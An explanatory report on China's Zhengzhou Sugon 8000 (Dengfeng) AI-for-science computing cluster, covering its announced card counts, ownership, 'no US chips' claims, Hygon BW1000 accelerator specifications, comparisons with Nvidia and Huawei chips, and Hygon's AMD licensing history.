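# China's Zhengzhou AI-for-science cluster and its domestic Sugon accelerators

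## The Zhengzhou cluster and what has been announced about it

Sugon 8000, or Dengfeng, is a computing cluster in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province in central China. It runs scientific simulations and artificial-intelligence models on Chinese accelerator chips, and researchers and companies rent time on it through a state-backed platform, the national supercomputing network. On 14 April 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that 60,000 of these accelerators were in operation, up from just over 30,000 when trial operation began on 5 February. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried the report in English as *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). Chik's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months* retold it in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, under a headline that ends "using no US chips", and other outlets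 repeated the phrase. In July the cluster's builder, the company Sugon, put the number of accelerators at 100,000 and gave the machine its present name.

### Accelerators, clusters and number precision

An accelerator is a processor board that does very many arithmetic operations in parallel. An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles varied instructions quickly but only a few at a time, whereas most of an accelerator's silicon consists of thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) were the first mass-market chips of this type. They suit neural networks and many physical simulations because both mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Chinese reports count accelerators in "cards", while English reports of the same announcements usually call them "chips".

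A cluster is a set of computers on a network fast enough for one job to use all of them. This is hard to achieve with sixty thousand accelerators because a program spread over all of them has to exchange partial results constantly, and one slow card holds up the rest. Sugon's senior vice-president Li Bin told the financial reporter 杨 (2026), in *探访国家超算互联网核心节点*, that going from 10,000 cards to 100,000 is more than multiplying by ten, and that the main difficulty is getting the performance the hardware ought to give. Official descriptions of Zhengzhou use "cluster" and "pool of computing power" interchangeably, but the accelerators in a pool may serve separate customers and need little communication with each other.

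Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise. FP64, the most precise format discussed here, keeps about sixteen significant digits. FP32 keeps about seven and BF16 only two or three, while INT8 can represent only 256 whole numbers. A weather model simulates the atmosphere in thousands of small time steps, and rounding errors accumulate, so it often needs FP64. A neural network can use less precise arithmetic and runs much faster with it. A speed figure is therefore meaningless without the format. Speeds for machines of this size are measured in exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of operations a second, and the same accelerator can be many times faster in a short format than in FP64. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the Zhengzhou cluster supports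 the whole range from FP64 to INT8.

That range matters because the site is meant for AI for science, the use of machine-learning models in research, which Chinese sources shorten to AI4S. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) gives drug discovery, new materials and clean energy as examples. The model often works alongside a conventional simulation. For example, it might predict the forces between atoms while the simulation uses those forces to move the atoms. Chinese centres have tended to put the two kinds of work on separate machines. Sun Wei, an engineer at the Zhengzhou site, compared this to a person who does research with the left hand and AI with the right, with no information passing between them (师 and 郭, *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？*, Henan Daily, 2026). The Zhengzhou cluster is designed to let one job use both kinds of arithmetic without moving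 its data to another cluster.

### Sugon, Hygon and the national supercomputing network

Sugon, formally Dawning Information Industry, is a listed company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation. It builds supercomputers, servers and storage. Hygon, a chip designer in which Sugon owns a stake, supplies processors for the cluster and sells its accelerators as DCUs, short for Deep Computing Units. The announcements do not clearly separate the two companies' roles. Chik wrote that Sugon produced the accelerator cards, while 陈 credited "Hygon and other domestic chips" with the hardware foundation. According to *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026), from the technology news site 快科技, the design lets accelerator cards of several Chinese brands run side by side. Nobody has published the mix, so "60,000 Sugon accelerators" may be shorthand.

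The national supercomputing network, also translated as the "supercomputing internet", links computing centres across China and sells access to them. SCNet's website offers AI computing, conventional high-performance computing, storage, rented servers and an app store. China Daily reported that the Ministry of Science and Technology guided the network's construction so that university groups and small companies could use large machines without building their own. In April the network had over 3 million CPU cores and more than 200,000 GPUs. In July 师 and 郭 gave the totals as over 3.5 million and 250,000. These figures cover every centre on the network, not just the Zhengzhou machine. The rise of about 50,000 GPUs is roughly consistent with the 40,000 cards that Sugon added in Zhengzhou over the same months, though all of these are round numbers from interested parties.

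Zhengzhou is the network's "core node", responsible for scheduling work across the other sites as well as running its own. Sun said the city was chosen for its place on the internet backbone and because large-model training is sensitive to delay. The backbone connection is a good reason to put a scheduling centre there, but sensitivity to delay is a weaker one, because the delay that slows training is between cards inside the building and would be the same in any city.

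It is less clear who owns the cluster than who built it. In *关于曙光信息产业股份有限公司向不特定对象发行可转换公司债券申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), a reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange about a planned bond issue, 中科曙光 (Sugon) describes itself as the contractor that built the units in Zhengzhou. Henan's governor, Wang Kai, and Sugon's chairman, Li Jun, declared the node open together in July, according to the science journalist 赵 (2026) in *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！*. Three weeks later, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, presented the node as a major project in its programme of six national infrastructure networks, 赵 (2026) reported in *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点*. The same article says that central ministries lead the building of the supercomputing network.

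Central government sponsors the network, the province hosts and promotes the node, and Sugon built the machine and has made most of the public statements about it. None of these accounts names the legal owner of the hardware, the operating company or the investor. The 中科曙光 filing does show one instance of state funding, a 2021 project under the national key research programme to develop a "Sugon 8000 high-performance computer system". The Zhengzhou cluster that now has this name came five years later, and Sugon does not explain how much of the project's design went into it.

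The core node is also easy to confuse with the older National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou. Construction of that centre began in 2019, and its machine, Songshan, passed its acceptance test in 2020. 师 and 郭 treated the two as separate institutions, with separate photographs, spokesmen and achievements; the centre's director is Shang Jiandong. Documents from 2021 also suggest that they are separate. In March Zhengzhou University's *The First Science and Technology Project for Innovation Ecosystem Construction* (2021) announced 43.1 million yuan from two provincial departments for thirteen projects at the centre. In December the university bought network-security services for the centre for 1.465 million yuan (郑州大学, 2021), so it very probably runs the centre, or did then. No such document links the university to the core node.

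The older centre also runs programs on Chinese DCU accelerators, including a weather-forecasting system for the provincial environmental authorities. A scientific result described as coming from the Zhengzhou supercomputing centre on domestic accelerators may therefore be unrelated to the 2026 cluster.

### From one unit to 100,000 cards

Before it showed the cluster, Sugon unveiled the building block, a system of 10,000 accelerators called scaleX, at a conference in Kunshan, near Shanghai, on 18 December 2025. Pandaily covered the event in *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* (2025). According to the stock-exchange filing, a scaleX unit can hold 10,240 cards and a single cabinet holds 640, so a full unit has sixteen cabinets.

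Three units went into trial operation in Zhengzhou on 5 February 2026. At 10,240 cards each, they would hold 30,720 cards, which matches the "over 30,000" in Xinhua's report. Elsewhere in the filing, Sugon mentions six units of the 10,000-card class running at the site. Six full units would hold 61,440 cards, close to the 60,000 figure of 14 April. These matches suggest that the published numbers are units multiplied by capacity. They are probably not counts of working cards on a given day, since some cards are always out of service in a machine of this size.

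The cluster officially opened in July with over 100,000 cards, probably on 9 July. Both 赵 and 快科技 place the ceremony at the Henan artificial intelligence conference on that date, and 快科技 published its report the same day, using the word "today". Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026) instead gives the day as Wednesday, which was 8 July. On 10 July, at a conference of its own industry alliance, Sugon announced that the cluster was complete and named it Sugon 8000 (Dengfeng). "Dengfeng" means reaching the summit. Sugon also announced a second 100,000-card system, to be developed with a Beijing institute for AI in science. English sources sometimes translate the company's name, so China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the machine the Dawning 8000.

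The site opened in two stages, so English-language coverage may give the impression that it opened twice. The accelerators moved from trial to regular operation in April, and the node as a whole opened in July, with its scheduling role and its offers to new users.

The planning agency's statement of 31 July gives a lower count than 100,000. Its spokesman, as 赵 reported, referred to *shuwan*, "several tens of thousands", of domestic AI chips running stably. Chinese has an ordinary word for a hundred thousand, and an official with a milestone to advertise would be expected to use it. The spokesman may have been speaking loosely or working from an older briefing, or 100,000 cards may have been installed with fewer running. The statement is too short to establish which explanation is right, but it is the only count that does not come from Sugon, the network or the press quoting them.

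### "Domestically made" and "no US chips"

The wording of the announcements differs more than their numbers do.

| Source | Origin of the chips | What "largest" or "first" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, relaying CCTV | "domestically made" accelerators | scientific AI clusters in China |
| CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel | "domestic" accelerators | scientific AI computing in China |
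| China Daily, April | six types of "self-developed" core chips | Chinese sites dedicated to AI for science |
| 中科曙光, stock-exchange filing | a pool of domestic AI computing power | single pools of domestic AI hardware in China |
| 陈, on Sugon's July announcement | "fully domestic" cluster | first of 100,000 cards in China |
| Chik, South China Morning Post | "no US chips" in the headline, "domestically made" in the text | scientific AI clusters in China |

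The phrase "no US chips" comes from a newspaper headline. Chik's account of the CCTV broadcast, under that headline, uses the state media's weaker wording, "domestically made AI accelerator chips". The Star's *China doubles 'AI for science' computing scale in two months* (2026) is a syndicated copy for Malaysian readers that keeps the headline. Raj's *China boosts 'AI for Science' computing in 2 months without US chips*, published in India, moves the phrase into its opening sentence, where it reads as a reported fact about the February trial. The chinaaidispatch newsletter's *60,000 Chips, Zero From Nvidia* makes the still stronger claim that the accelerators include none from "Nvidia, AMD, or any Western supplier".

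"No US chips" is a broader claim than "domestically made accelerators" because it also covers the ordinary processors, network, memory and storage. Sugon's phrase "fully domestic" comes close to the broader claim, and the headline may turn out to be fair, but the company is describing its own product. Li Bin told 杨 that six *domestic* chips support the system, while China Daily described them as six *self-developed* chips, and neither account lists them. Sugon still uses American parts elsewhere in its range. The 中科曙光 filing includes a plan to replace switch chips from the US company Broadcom in a line of storage arrays, but it does not indicate that any such arrays are in Zhengzhou. The announcements also do not specify what "domestic" means for a chip's design and manufacture.

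Almost every source limits "largest" to China and to scientific AI, or to domestic hardware. 快科技 narrows it further, to the largest single pool of domestic computing power connected to the network since its launch. Chik, again citing CCTV, calls the cluster the "most powerful" in its class, which is a claim about speed, but CCTV gave no speed figure. 师 and 郭 drop these limits and call it the only single 100,000-card cluster in the world. That is wrong unless they mean clusters of Chinese cards, since US companies were already running Nvidia clusters of that size.

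### What the doubling says about production

Several commentators were more impressed by the pace than by the size. According to chinaaidispatch, capacity doubled in 60 days, "which means Sugon can actually manufacture at scale". The same passage also says the doubling took four months, while the period from 5 February to 14 April is 68 days. If the inference held, it would matter a good deal, because China's output of accelerators is one of the main unknowns in the debate over US export controls.

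The announcements do not show how many cards Sugon made between early February and mid-April. They report about 30,000 cards in operation at the start of that period and 60,000 at the end, so at least 60,000 had left the factory by mid-April. All 60,000 may already have been in Zhengzhou in February, with Sugon commissioning them in two batches, in which case it could have made none during those ten weeks. Or it may have made far more than 30,000 and shipped the extra cards elsewhere.

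There are reasons to favour some version of the first story. An advanced chip usually spends around three months in fabrication, before packaging, testing and assembly into servers, so most of the chips that came into use in April must have been in production before the trial began. Sugon also reports that its 640-card cabinet passed a stability run of more than 30 days. If Sugon put the new units through a similar test, the cards were on site by the middle of March. The site also grows in whole units of about 10,000 cards, so its published size would rise in jumps regardless of the pace of production.

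The next increase also fits poorly with a doubling rate. Between 14 April and 9 July the count rose from 60,000 to 100,000 cards, or roughly 465 a day over 86 days, compared with about 440 a day during the spring increase. That looks like steady installation. If the doubling had continued, the site would have had about 144,000 cards by the opening. The near-constant pace could reflect a steady supply of new cards or, just as easily, a construction schedule designed to finish in time for two July conferences.

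In the 中科曙光 filing, Sugon says it has deployed more than 500,000 accelerator cards in over twenty large clusters over the past ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 50,000 a year, or 9,300 in 68 days. The spring increase in Zhengzhou was more than three times the 68-day figure. Deployment has surely not been even, though, and the total covers "heterogeneous" cards without a breakdown by maker, so it could include foreign ones. Adding 30,000 cards in ten weeks is still a lot for Sugon, but this comparison doesn't show whether the cards came from a burst of production or a stockpile.

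If the July count is right, Chinese suppliers had by then delivered at least 100,000 accelerators to a single customer. This gives a minimum for their cumulative output, but estimating their production rate would require factory records, dated shipments or serial numbers.

### The evidence behind the numbers, and the gaps

The April figure of 60,000 has essentially one origin, so the number of articles repeating it does not make it more reliable. Xinhua, CGTN and Chik all cite CCTV or its parent, China Media Group, and the Malaysian and Indian stories are based on Chik's. China Daily attributes its version to Sugon.

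The bond filing is stronger evidence than the press reports because false statements in it carry legal liability. Sugon's legal representative, Li Jun, declared that the reply contained no false records, misleading statements or major omissions. In it, Sugon repeats the February and April dates and says the 60,000 cards are running stably. Its sponsoring bank, CITIC Securities, also vouched for the reply, but for this part the bank reviewed only documents (feasibility studies, research registers, industry reports and news coverage), and its checks did not include a visit to Zhengzhou. Because the bank relied partly on news coverage, its confirmation may not be independent of the press reports.

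Reporters 师 and 郭 walked through the cluster's machine room on 16 July and saw servers sitting in boiling coolant behind the cabinet windows. 杨 had described much the same scene two days earlier. These visits are strong evidence that the cluster exists, but they don't establish how many cards it has, and a reporter cannot tell by looking whether a card is busy, idle or broken.

Together, the announcements are good evidence that a large installation exists in Zhengzhou, that Sugon built it, and that it grew in stages on roughly the dates given. They support the card counts to the nearest unit or so, though the planning agency's "tens of thousands" is a reason for some caution about the July count. They contain little of what an engineer or buyer would ask about next. 陈 names Hygon but not the accelerator model, so readers can't look up its memory or speed. The announcements also omit the site's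 total power draw.

Sugon promotes the machine as covering every precision, but in the 中科曙光 filing it lists one 10,240-card unit at more than 5 EFLOPS without giving a number format. Its total for all the AI computing it has built and operated across more than 30 cities is over 30 EFLOPS on one page and over 10 on another, where the text still describes Zhengzhou as a 30,000-card site. At more than 5 EFLOPS each, the six Zhengzhou units would alone account for the entire larger total. Either the figures mix number formats or some of them are out of date.

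Sugon does not say what the Zhengzhou cluster cost or who paid for it. It was asking investors for up to 8 billion yuan, including 3.5 billion to develop the next generation of these clusters, and the filing itemises that request down to the network cables.

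## Accelerator specifications and the cluster's theoretical maximum

The announcements do not name the accelerator model, but a paper by some of the cluster's users does. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes running a plasma simulation on Sugon 8000 (Dengfeng) and identifies its accelerator as the Hygon BW1000. It gives the card's peak FP64 speed as 30 TFLOPS, where one TFLOPS is a trillion operations a second, or a millionth of an EFLOPS. The card has 64 GB of HBM2e, a type of high-bandwidth memory with chips stacked beside the processor, and can read or write 1.8 terabytes a second (TB/s). If every card is a BW1000, the cluster's theoretical maximum in FP64 was 1.8 EFLOPS in April and 3.0 EFLOPS in July. Its maximum for AI work is less certain, because Sugon has published a speed without specifying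 the number format.

### The BW1000 and earlier Hygon cards

The identification of the card is more reliable than its peak figures. Several of the paper's authors work at the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou, including its director, Shang Jiandong, and they ran their program on the hardware. But they did not measure the peak figures, and probably took them from Hygon's documentation. Their entry for an older Nvidia card, the V100, agrees with Nvidia's specifications, which suggests that they copied carefully. Their largest run used eight accelerators in two servers, so the paper is direct evidence about only a tiny part of the cluster.

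Fan and colleagues give no BF16 or INT8 speed, power draw or release date for the card. They used version 25.04 of Hygon's programming toolkit. If that number is a year and month, as is common, Hygon was probably supporting the card by spring 2025. The cabinet's cooling capacity gives only a loose upper limit on the card's power draw. 陈 reports that the cooling system can handle cabinets in the megawatt class, and Sugon puts 640 cards in a cabinet. One megawatt would allow about 1,560 watts per card, but that also has to power the ordinary processors and the network equipment.

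Hygon's earlier cards give a rough idea of what to expect, although public figures for them conflict. EvoKernel's *海光 DCU K100*, an entry in a third-party table of chip specifications, lists that 2024 card at 192 TFLOPS in BF16, 384 trillion operations a second in INT8 and 600 watts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, instead list two cards, a K100 with only 24.5 TFLOPS in FP16, which normally runs at the same speed as BF16, and a K100-AI with 192 TFLOPS. The K100-AI does exist, since 杨超 of Hygon (2025), in *软硬协同*, named it as the card on which physicists now train a language model for their field. EvoKernel has probably merged the two cards. It also lists the K100 with more memory and a third more bandwidth than the BW1000, which is possible but odd for an earlier model, so its 600-watt figure is weak evidence about either K100 card.

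### How an accelerator reaches its peak speed

The BW1000 contains many compute units, each with its own arithmetic circuits and a small store of very fast memory called registers. A program starts thousands of threads, which the hardware runs in groups of 64 called wavefronts. Every thread in a wavefront carries out the same instruction on different data. While one wavefront waits for data from the card's main memory, the compute unit works on another, but this hides the delay only if enough wavefronts are ready. Fan and colleagues explain that a complicated routine needs more registers per thread, so fewer wavefronts fit on a compute unit. If the registers run out, some data spills into main memory and the routine can become much slower.

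Modern accelerators also have matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, that multiply small square tables of numbers as a single operation. Multiplying two 16-by-16 tables takes 8,192 multiplications and additions but only 512 input numbers, so the unit does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications, and these units provide most of an accelerator's AI speed.

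Bu Jingde, Sugon's chief engineer for high-end computing, said in *国之重器！它“大尺度”支撑起十大世界级科研应用* (赵, 2026) that the company had designed matrix units supporting FP64 and FP32 to speed up a simulation of atoms. Fan and colleagues do not say whether the BW1000's 30 TFLOPS is the speed of its matrix units or its ordinary ones. The matrix units of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, double its FP64 speed. If the BW1000's do the same and 30 TFLOPS is its ordinary speed, the cluster's FP64 peak for matrix work would be twice what that figure implies.

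The manufacturer calculates peak speed by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each completes per clock tick and by the ticks per second. This assumes that every unit has numbers to work on at every tick, but memory often cannot supply them that fast. To reach 30 TFLOPS at 1.8 TB/s, the BW1000 has to do about 17 operations for every byte it fetches, or 133 for every eight-byte FP64 number. Adding two long lists of FP64 numbers takes one operation for every 24 bytes moved, since the card reads two numbers and writes one. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the card to 0.075 TFLOPS on this task, or 0.25% of its peak.

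Engineers call the general rule the roofline model:

achievable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

By this rule, memory limits many scientific programs. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) applied the rule to the double-precision routines of an optical control system and found that memory was the bottleneck on every modern high-performance chip in its survey. Memory can also limit AI programs. When a language model writes text for one user, the accelerator reads each two-byte weight and does about two operations with it, so a BW1000 would reach about 1.8 TFLOPS. Serving many users at once lets the card reuse each weight and get much closer to its peak.

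The gap between compute speed and memory bandwidth has widened as chips have improved. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), BF16 speed rose about sevenfold between Nvidia's A100 and B200, while memory bandwidth rose about fourfold. Similarly, in Fan and colleagues' comparison, the BW1000 has 4.3 times the FP64 peak of the V100 but only twice its bandwidth.

### The cluster's peak in FP64 and AI formats

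At 30 TFLOPS of FP64 per card, the cluster's theoretical maximum is 1.8 EFLOPS with the 60,000 cards of April 2026 and 3.0 EFLOPS with the 100,000 cards of July. At 64 GB per card, total memory is 3.84 petabytes in April and 6.4 petabytes in July. No single program can use all of this as if it were one memory, because each card reads its own 64 GB much faster than the other cards' memory. 杨超 gave 2,000 PFLOPS, or 2 EFLOPS, as the total FP64 capacity of a network of large sites across China in August 2025. The Zhengzhou cards of April 2026 alone would provide 90% of that capacity.

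These totals assume that every card is a BW1000, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. 快科技 reported that the cluster's design allows several brands of accelerator, and Sugon could also have installed different Hygon models at different stages. The trade site Wccftech reports that Hygon is developing a new DCU for AI training. A few thousand different cards would hardly change the FP64 total, but if the 40,000 cards added after April were a newer model, the July figure could be well off.

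The estimate for AI formats starts from Sugon's figure of over 5 EFLOPS for one 10,240-card scaleX unit. *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统* (李, 2025) reported this figure from the unit's launch, again without a number format. Dividing 5 EFLOPS by 10,240 gives 488 TFLOPS per card. This is sixteen times the BW1000's FP64 peak, so the format cannot be FP64. FP32 is also very unlikely, since chips usually run FP32 at about twice their FP64 speed.

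If the 5 EFLOPS refers to BF16, the cluster's BF16 peak was about 29 EFLOPS with 60,000 cards and 49 EFLOPS with 100,000. Its INT8 peak would be about twice as high, at 59 and 98 EFLOPS, because chips of this type usually run INT8 at double the BF16 speed. If the 5 EFLOPS refers to INT8, then 29 and 49 EFLOPS were the INT8 peaks, and the BF16 peaks were half that, about 15 and 24 EFLOPS.

The BF16 reading is somewhat more likely, because the industry usually rates AI hardware in 16-bit formats. Li and colleagues describe a Chinese billing unit and an American futures contract that both define computing power in FP16. But they also report that Chinese national statistics convert computing capacity from FP32 peaks, so a Chinese total that doesn't state its format is ambiguous. The true BF16 figure could even be below the range, because Sugon may have counted sparsity, a technique in which the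 hardware skips some of the zeros in a table. Manufacturers sometimes double a rating this way. 李's report also does not name the card in the scaleX unit, so applying that card's speed to the BW1000 is a second assumption.

### Comparison with Nvidia and Huawei chips

*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), a paper on doing precise scientific arithmetic with short number formats, gives peak speeds without sparsity for four Nvidia chips, including the H100, from 2022, and Rubin, the newest. The table compares them with the BW1000 and two Huawei chips. The BW1000's AI speeds are derived from Sugon's figure. All speeds are in TFLOPS except those for INT8, which are in trillions of operations a second.

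| Chip | FP64, ordinary units | FP64, matrix units | BF16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon BW1000 | 30, type of unit not stated | see left | 244 to 488, derived | 488 to 977, derived |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 40 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 1.3 | about 1.2 | 2,500 | about 165 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 33 | about 200, emulated | 4,000 | about 250 |
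| Huawei Ascend 910C | no figure | no figure | 780, disputed | no figure |
| Huawei, current Ascend | not a listed format | not a listed format | about 490, derived | no figure |

On its product page, Huawei rates a system of 1,024 current Ascend chips at up to 1 EFLOPS in FP8, an eight-bit format, or about 977 TFLOPS a chip. BF16 normally runs at half the FP8 speed, so each chip would reach about 490 TFLOPS in BF16. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a higher BF16 figure, 780 TFLOPS, for the older 910C. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that Huawei probably intended to double the 910B's specifications in the 910C, then cut them back to the 910B's level. If so, the 910C's BF16 speed would be closer to 390 TFLOPS.

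The BW1000 is about as fast in BF16 as Huawei's current chip at the upper estimate and half as fast at the lower one. It also has FP64. The two companies' designs differ. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes an Ascend 910 made of two dies, each with 24 matrix cores and 48 separate vector cores, which handle 16-bit formats and INT8. 杨超 divided Chinese accelerators into general-purpose GPU designs and designs specialised for one field, and argued that the general-purpose designs adapt better to new AI methods. He works for Hygon, which sells the general-purpose kind, but his argument is especially strong for a site that also runs weather models and plasma simulations.

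People often compare clusters by converting them into H100s. The American futures contract that Li and colleagues describe even uses an hour of FP16 work on one H100 as its unit. To convert the Zhengzhou cluster, divide the BW1000's figure by the H100's and multiply by the number of cards. For BF16 at the upper estimate, 488 divided by 989 is 0.49, so 60,000 cards equal about 29,600 H100s. The last row uses the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s.

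| Basis of comparison | H100s per BW1000 | 60,000 cards | 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, if 5 EFLOPS means INT8 | 0.25 | 14,800 | 24,700 |
| BF16, if 5 EFLOPS means BF16 | 0.49 | 29,600 | 49,400 |
| FP64, against the H100's matrix units | 0.45 | 26,900 | 44,800 |
| FP64, against the H100's ordinary units | 0.88 | 52,900 | 88,200 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.54 | 32,200 | 53,700 |

For AI work, the July cluster's 100,000 cards equal roughly 25,000 to 50,000 H100s on paper. Among current chips, 6,000 to 12,000 Rubins would match the whole cluster in BF16. The cluster compares far better in FP64, where one BW1000 has over twenty times the speed of a B300.

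### FP64 and its cost in AI speed

Bu said in *从“算得快”到“算得准又用得上”* (卢, 2026) that more than 40 percent of the applications on the cluster combine conventional simulation with AI. In these applications, FP64 keeps rounding errors small in the simulation, while the AI part runs faster in lower-precision formats. He also said the chip itself supports FP64, FP32 and BF16, so a job can use all three on the same card.

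Supporting FP64 takes up chip area. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies. FP64 works with 53 binary digits and BF16 with 8, so an FP64 multiplier needs something like forty times the area. Each FP64 number also takes up four times as much memory and bandwidth. Leaving out FP64 frees space for more AI arithmetic. Nvidia largely did this with the B300, which has about 97 percent less FP64 speed than the B200 and 11 percent more BF16 speed. The BF16 figure understates the gain, because the B300's main improvement is in four-bit arithmetic. For a machine that trains neural networks in BF16, though, the gain looks modest, and keeping FP64 may have reduced the AI speed of Hygon's chip by less than the circuit sizes suggest. The BW1000's low BF16 figure must have other causes as well, since the H100 is faster in both FP64 and BF16.

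Some researchers think that FP64 hardware is no longer worth its space on the chip. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* argues for emulation, in which software combines several low-precision calculations into one precise result. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested emulation for FP32. It represents each FP32 number as three BF16 numbers, so one multiplication becomes nine. On Nvidia's GB200, this was still 2.4 times as fast as native FP32 for the matrix step of ecTrans, a weather-forecasting program. The whole program ran only 1.4 times as fast, which implies that the matrix step took about half the running time with native FP32.

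Emulation works well for large matrix multiplications, where the short-format units have plenty of spare speed, but it does little for the rest of a simulation. Memory speed usually limits that remaining work, so many programs will never use most of the BW1000's 30 TFLOPS, but they still need some FP64 speed. A B300 can do only about 1.4 FP64 operations for each FP64 number it fetches, so arithmetic could limit even a fairly simple simulation. Nvidia seems to have accepted this, since Rubin's ordinary units are back to about 33 TFLOPS in FP64, while its matrix units rely on emulation. Native FP64 also lets a centre with many existing simulation programs run them without first rewriting and rechecking them.

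### Peak figures and useful work

Even a correct peak is a poor guide to how quickly a card finishes a job. The BW1000's FP64 peak is 4.3 times that of the V100, but in Fan and colleagues' plasma simulation the BW1000 was at most 1.46 times as fast. Peaks can also mislead in comparisons of chips from the same manufacturer. CSET found that only about three-quarters of the advertised gain from Huawei's first Ascend 910 to the 910B came from better hardware.

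Adding up cards makes the problem worse, because the total is only right if they all work at full speed at once and never wait for each other. Li and colleagues, who work for a company developing a system to meter computing power, say the total leaves out slow links between chips, overheating, faults, competing users, and suppliers who overstate what they have. They rated several chips twice, once from datasheets and once by empirical calibration. The two ratings differed by 31 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910B and by 74 percent for AMD's MI300X. Their calibrated values cannot be reproduced from public data, so the size of the gaps is less convincing than the fact that the company needed a correction.

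Utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity in use, can also be a misleading guide to speed. 杨超 compared a Hygon card, whose model he did not name, with Nvidia's A100 on a neural network that reconstructs X-ray images. The Hygon card reached over 90 percent utilisation and the A100 only 60 percent, but the A100 trained the network faster, at 18 iterations a second against 12.

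## What "no US chips" covers: design, manufacture and export law

"No US chips" can mean that Sugon bought none of the cluster's chips from American companies, or that the cluster does not depend on American technology. The evidence supports something close to the first meaning, at least for the processors and the network. The second is wrong, because Hygon's ordinary processors derive from a design that the US company AMD licensed to Hygon, its accelerators run software written for AMD's programming interface, and whoever manufactures the chips almost certainly uses some American equipment. The accelerators' memory may well be Korean, which would fit the newspaper headline but not Sugon's phrase "fully domestic".

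### The six chips

Li Bin did not name the six domestic chips he mentioned to Yang, but the most likely candidates are Hygon's. Wccftech reports that Hygon has disclosed plans for exactly six chips, and names the foreign product each is meant to match.

| Hygon chip | What it does | Foreign counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| C86 processor (CPU) | runs the operating system and general code | Intel Xeon 6 |
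| DCU | accelerator | Nvidia A100 |
| PCIe 5.0 switch | connects the cards, drives and adapters inside a server | Broadcom's high-end switches |
| Scale-up switch | joins nearby accelerators into one tightly linked group | Nvidia NVLink and NVSwitch |
| scaleFabric 400G interface | connects a server to the cluster's network | Nvidia InfiniBand adapters |
| scaleFabric 400/800G switch | directs traffic between servers | Nvidia InfiniBand switches |

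Ubergizmo (2026) gives the same line-up, probably from the same disclosure. The line-up has six chips, the same number Li gives, and the last two share a name with the network that 陈 describes in Zhengzhou. The dates fit less well, because Wccftech expects production between 2026 and 2027 but the cluster already had 30,000 cards in February 2026. The cluster's CPUs are probably from an earlier generation than the C86 on the list. The DCU could be the BW1000 itself, since that card's memory bandwidth is between that of the two A100 versions. Li's six are probably these six types of chip, though not necessarily these six models.

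According to 陈, Sugon has developed the whole chain itself, from chips and storage to cooling and services. But the chips named in the same passage are from Hygon, a separate listed company. The two companies planned a merger in 2025 but called it off that December. In an investor briefing that month, 中科曙光 (2025) said that Hygon would concentrate on CPUs and DCUs while Sugon worked on networks, storage, cooling and software. Even this division is unclear, because Wccftech lists the scaleFabric chips as Hygon's while 杨 credits Sugon with the network. "Self-developed" seems to mean developed by Sugon and the companies around it.

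The six chips also don't include memory chips, flash chips or power regulators, and a server contains many of each. 陈 describes the cluster's storage system, ParaStor, as Sugon's own, but a storage system can use drives from any manufacturer, and the announcements don't identify the manufacturer. Seven years after the US government restricted sales to Sugon, the company was still planning to replace Broadcom switch chips in some of its storage arrays, so its range still included American parts.

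### AMD's joint venture with Hygon

In 2016 AMD agreed to license processor technology for $293 million to Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment, or THATIC, the company now called Hygon. The licence covered processors that use x86, an instruction set created by Intel. An instruction set is the basic commands that a processor can carry out, and a program compiled for one set will not normally run on a processor built for another. Most servers use x86, so a Chinese x86 processor can run existing software without conversion.

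The partners set up two companies in Chengdu. AMD owned 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics, and THATIC, its Chinese partner, owned 49%. AMD therefore controlled the company that held the licensed x86 technology and ordered chips from GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer. THATIC owned 70% of the other company, Haiguang Integrated Circuit, and AMD owned 30%. This second company adapted the design for the Chinese market and sold the finished processors.

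Their first processor, the Dhyana, went on sale in 2018. Its ownership and branding were Chinese, but its design was American and an American company manufactured it. It closely resembled the Epyc server chip, which used AMD's first-generation Zen cores, and Linux needed fewer than 200 lines of new code to support it. Its designers had replaced the standard encryption functions with Chinese ones. Reviewers who tested a Dhyana in 2020 found that it did whole-number arithmetic at essentially the same speed as the equivalent AMD chip, though some floating-point operations were slower.

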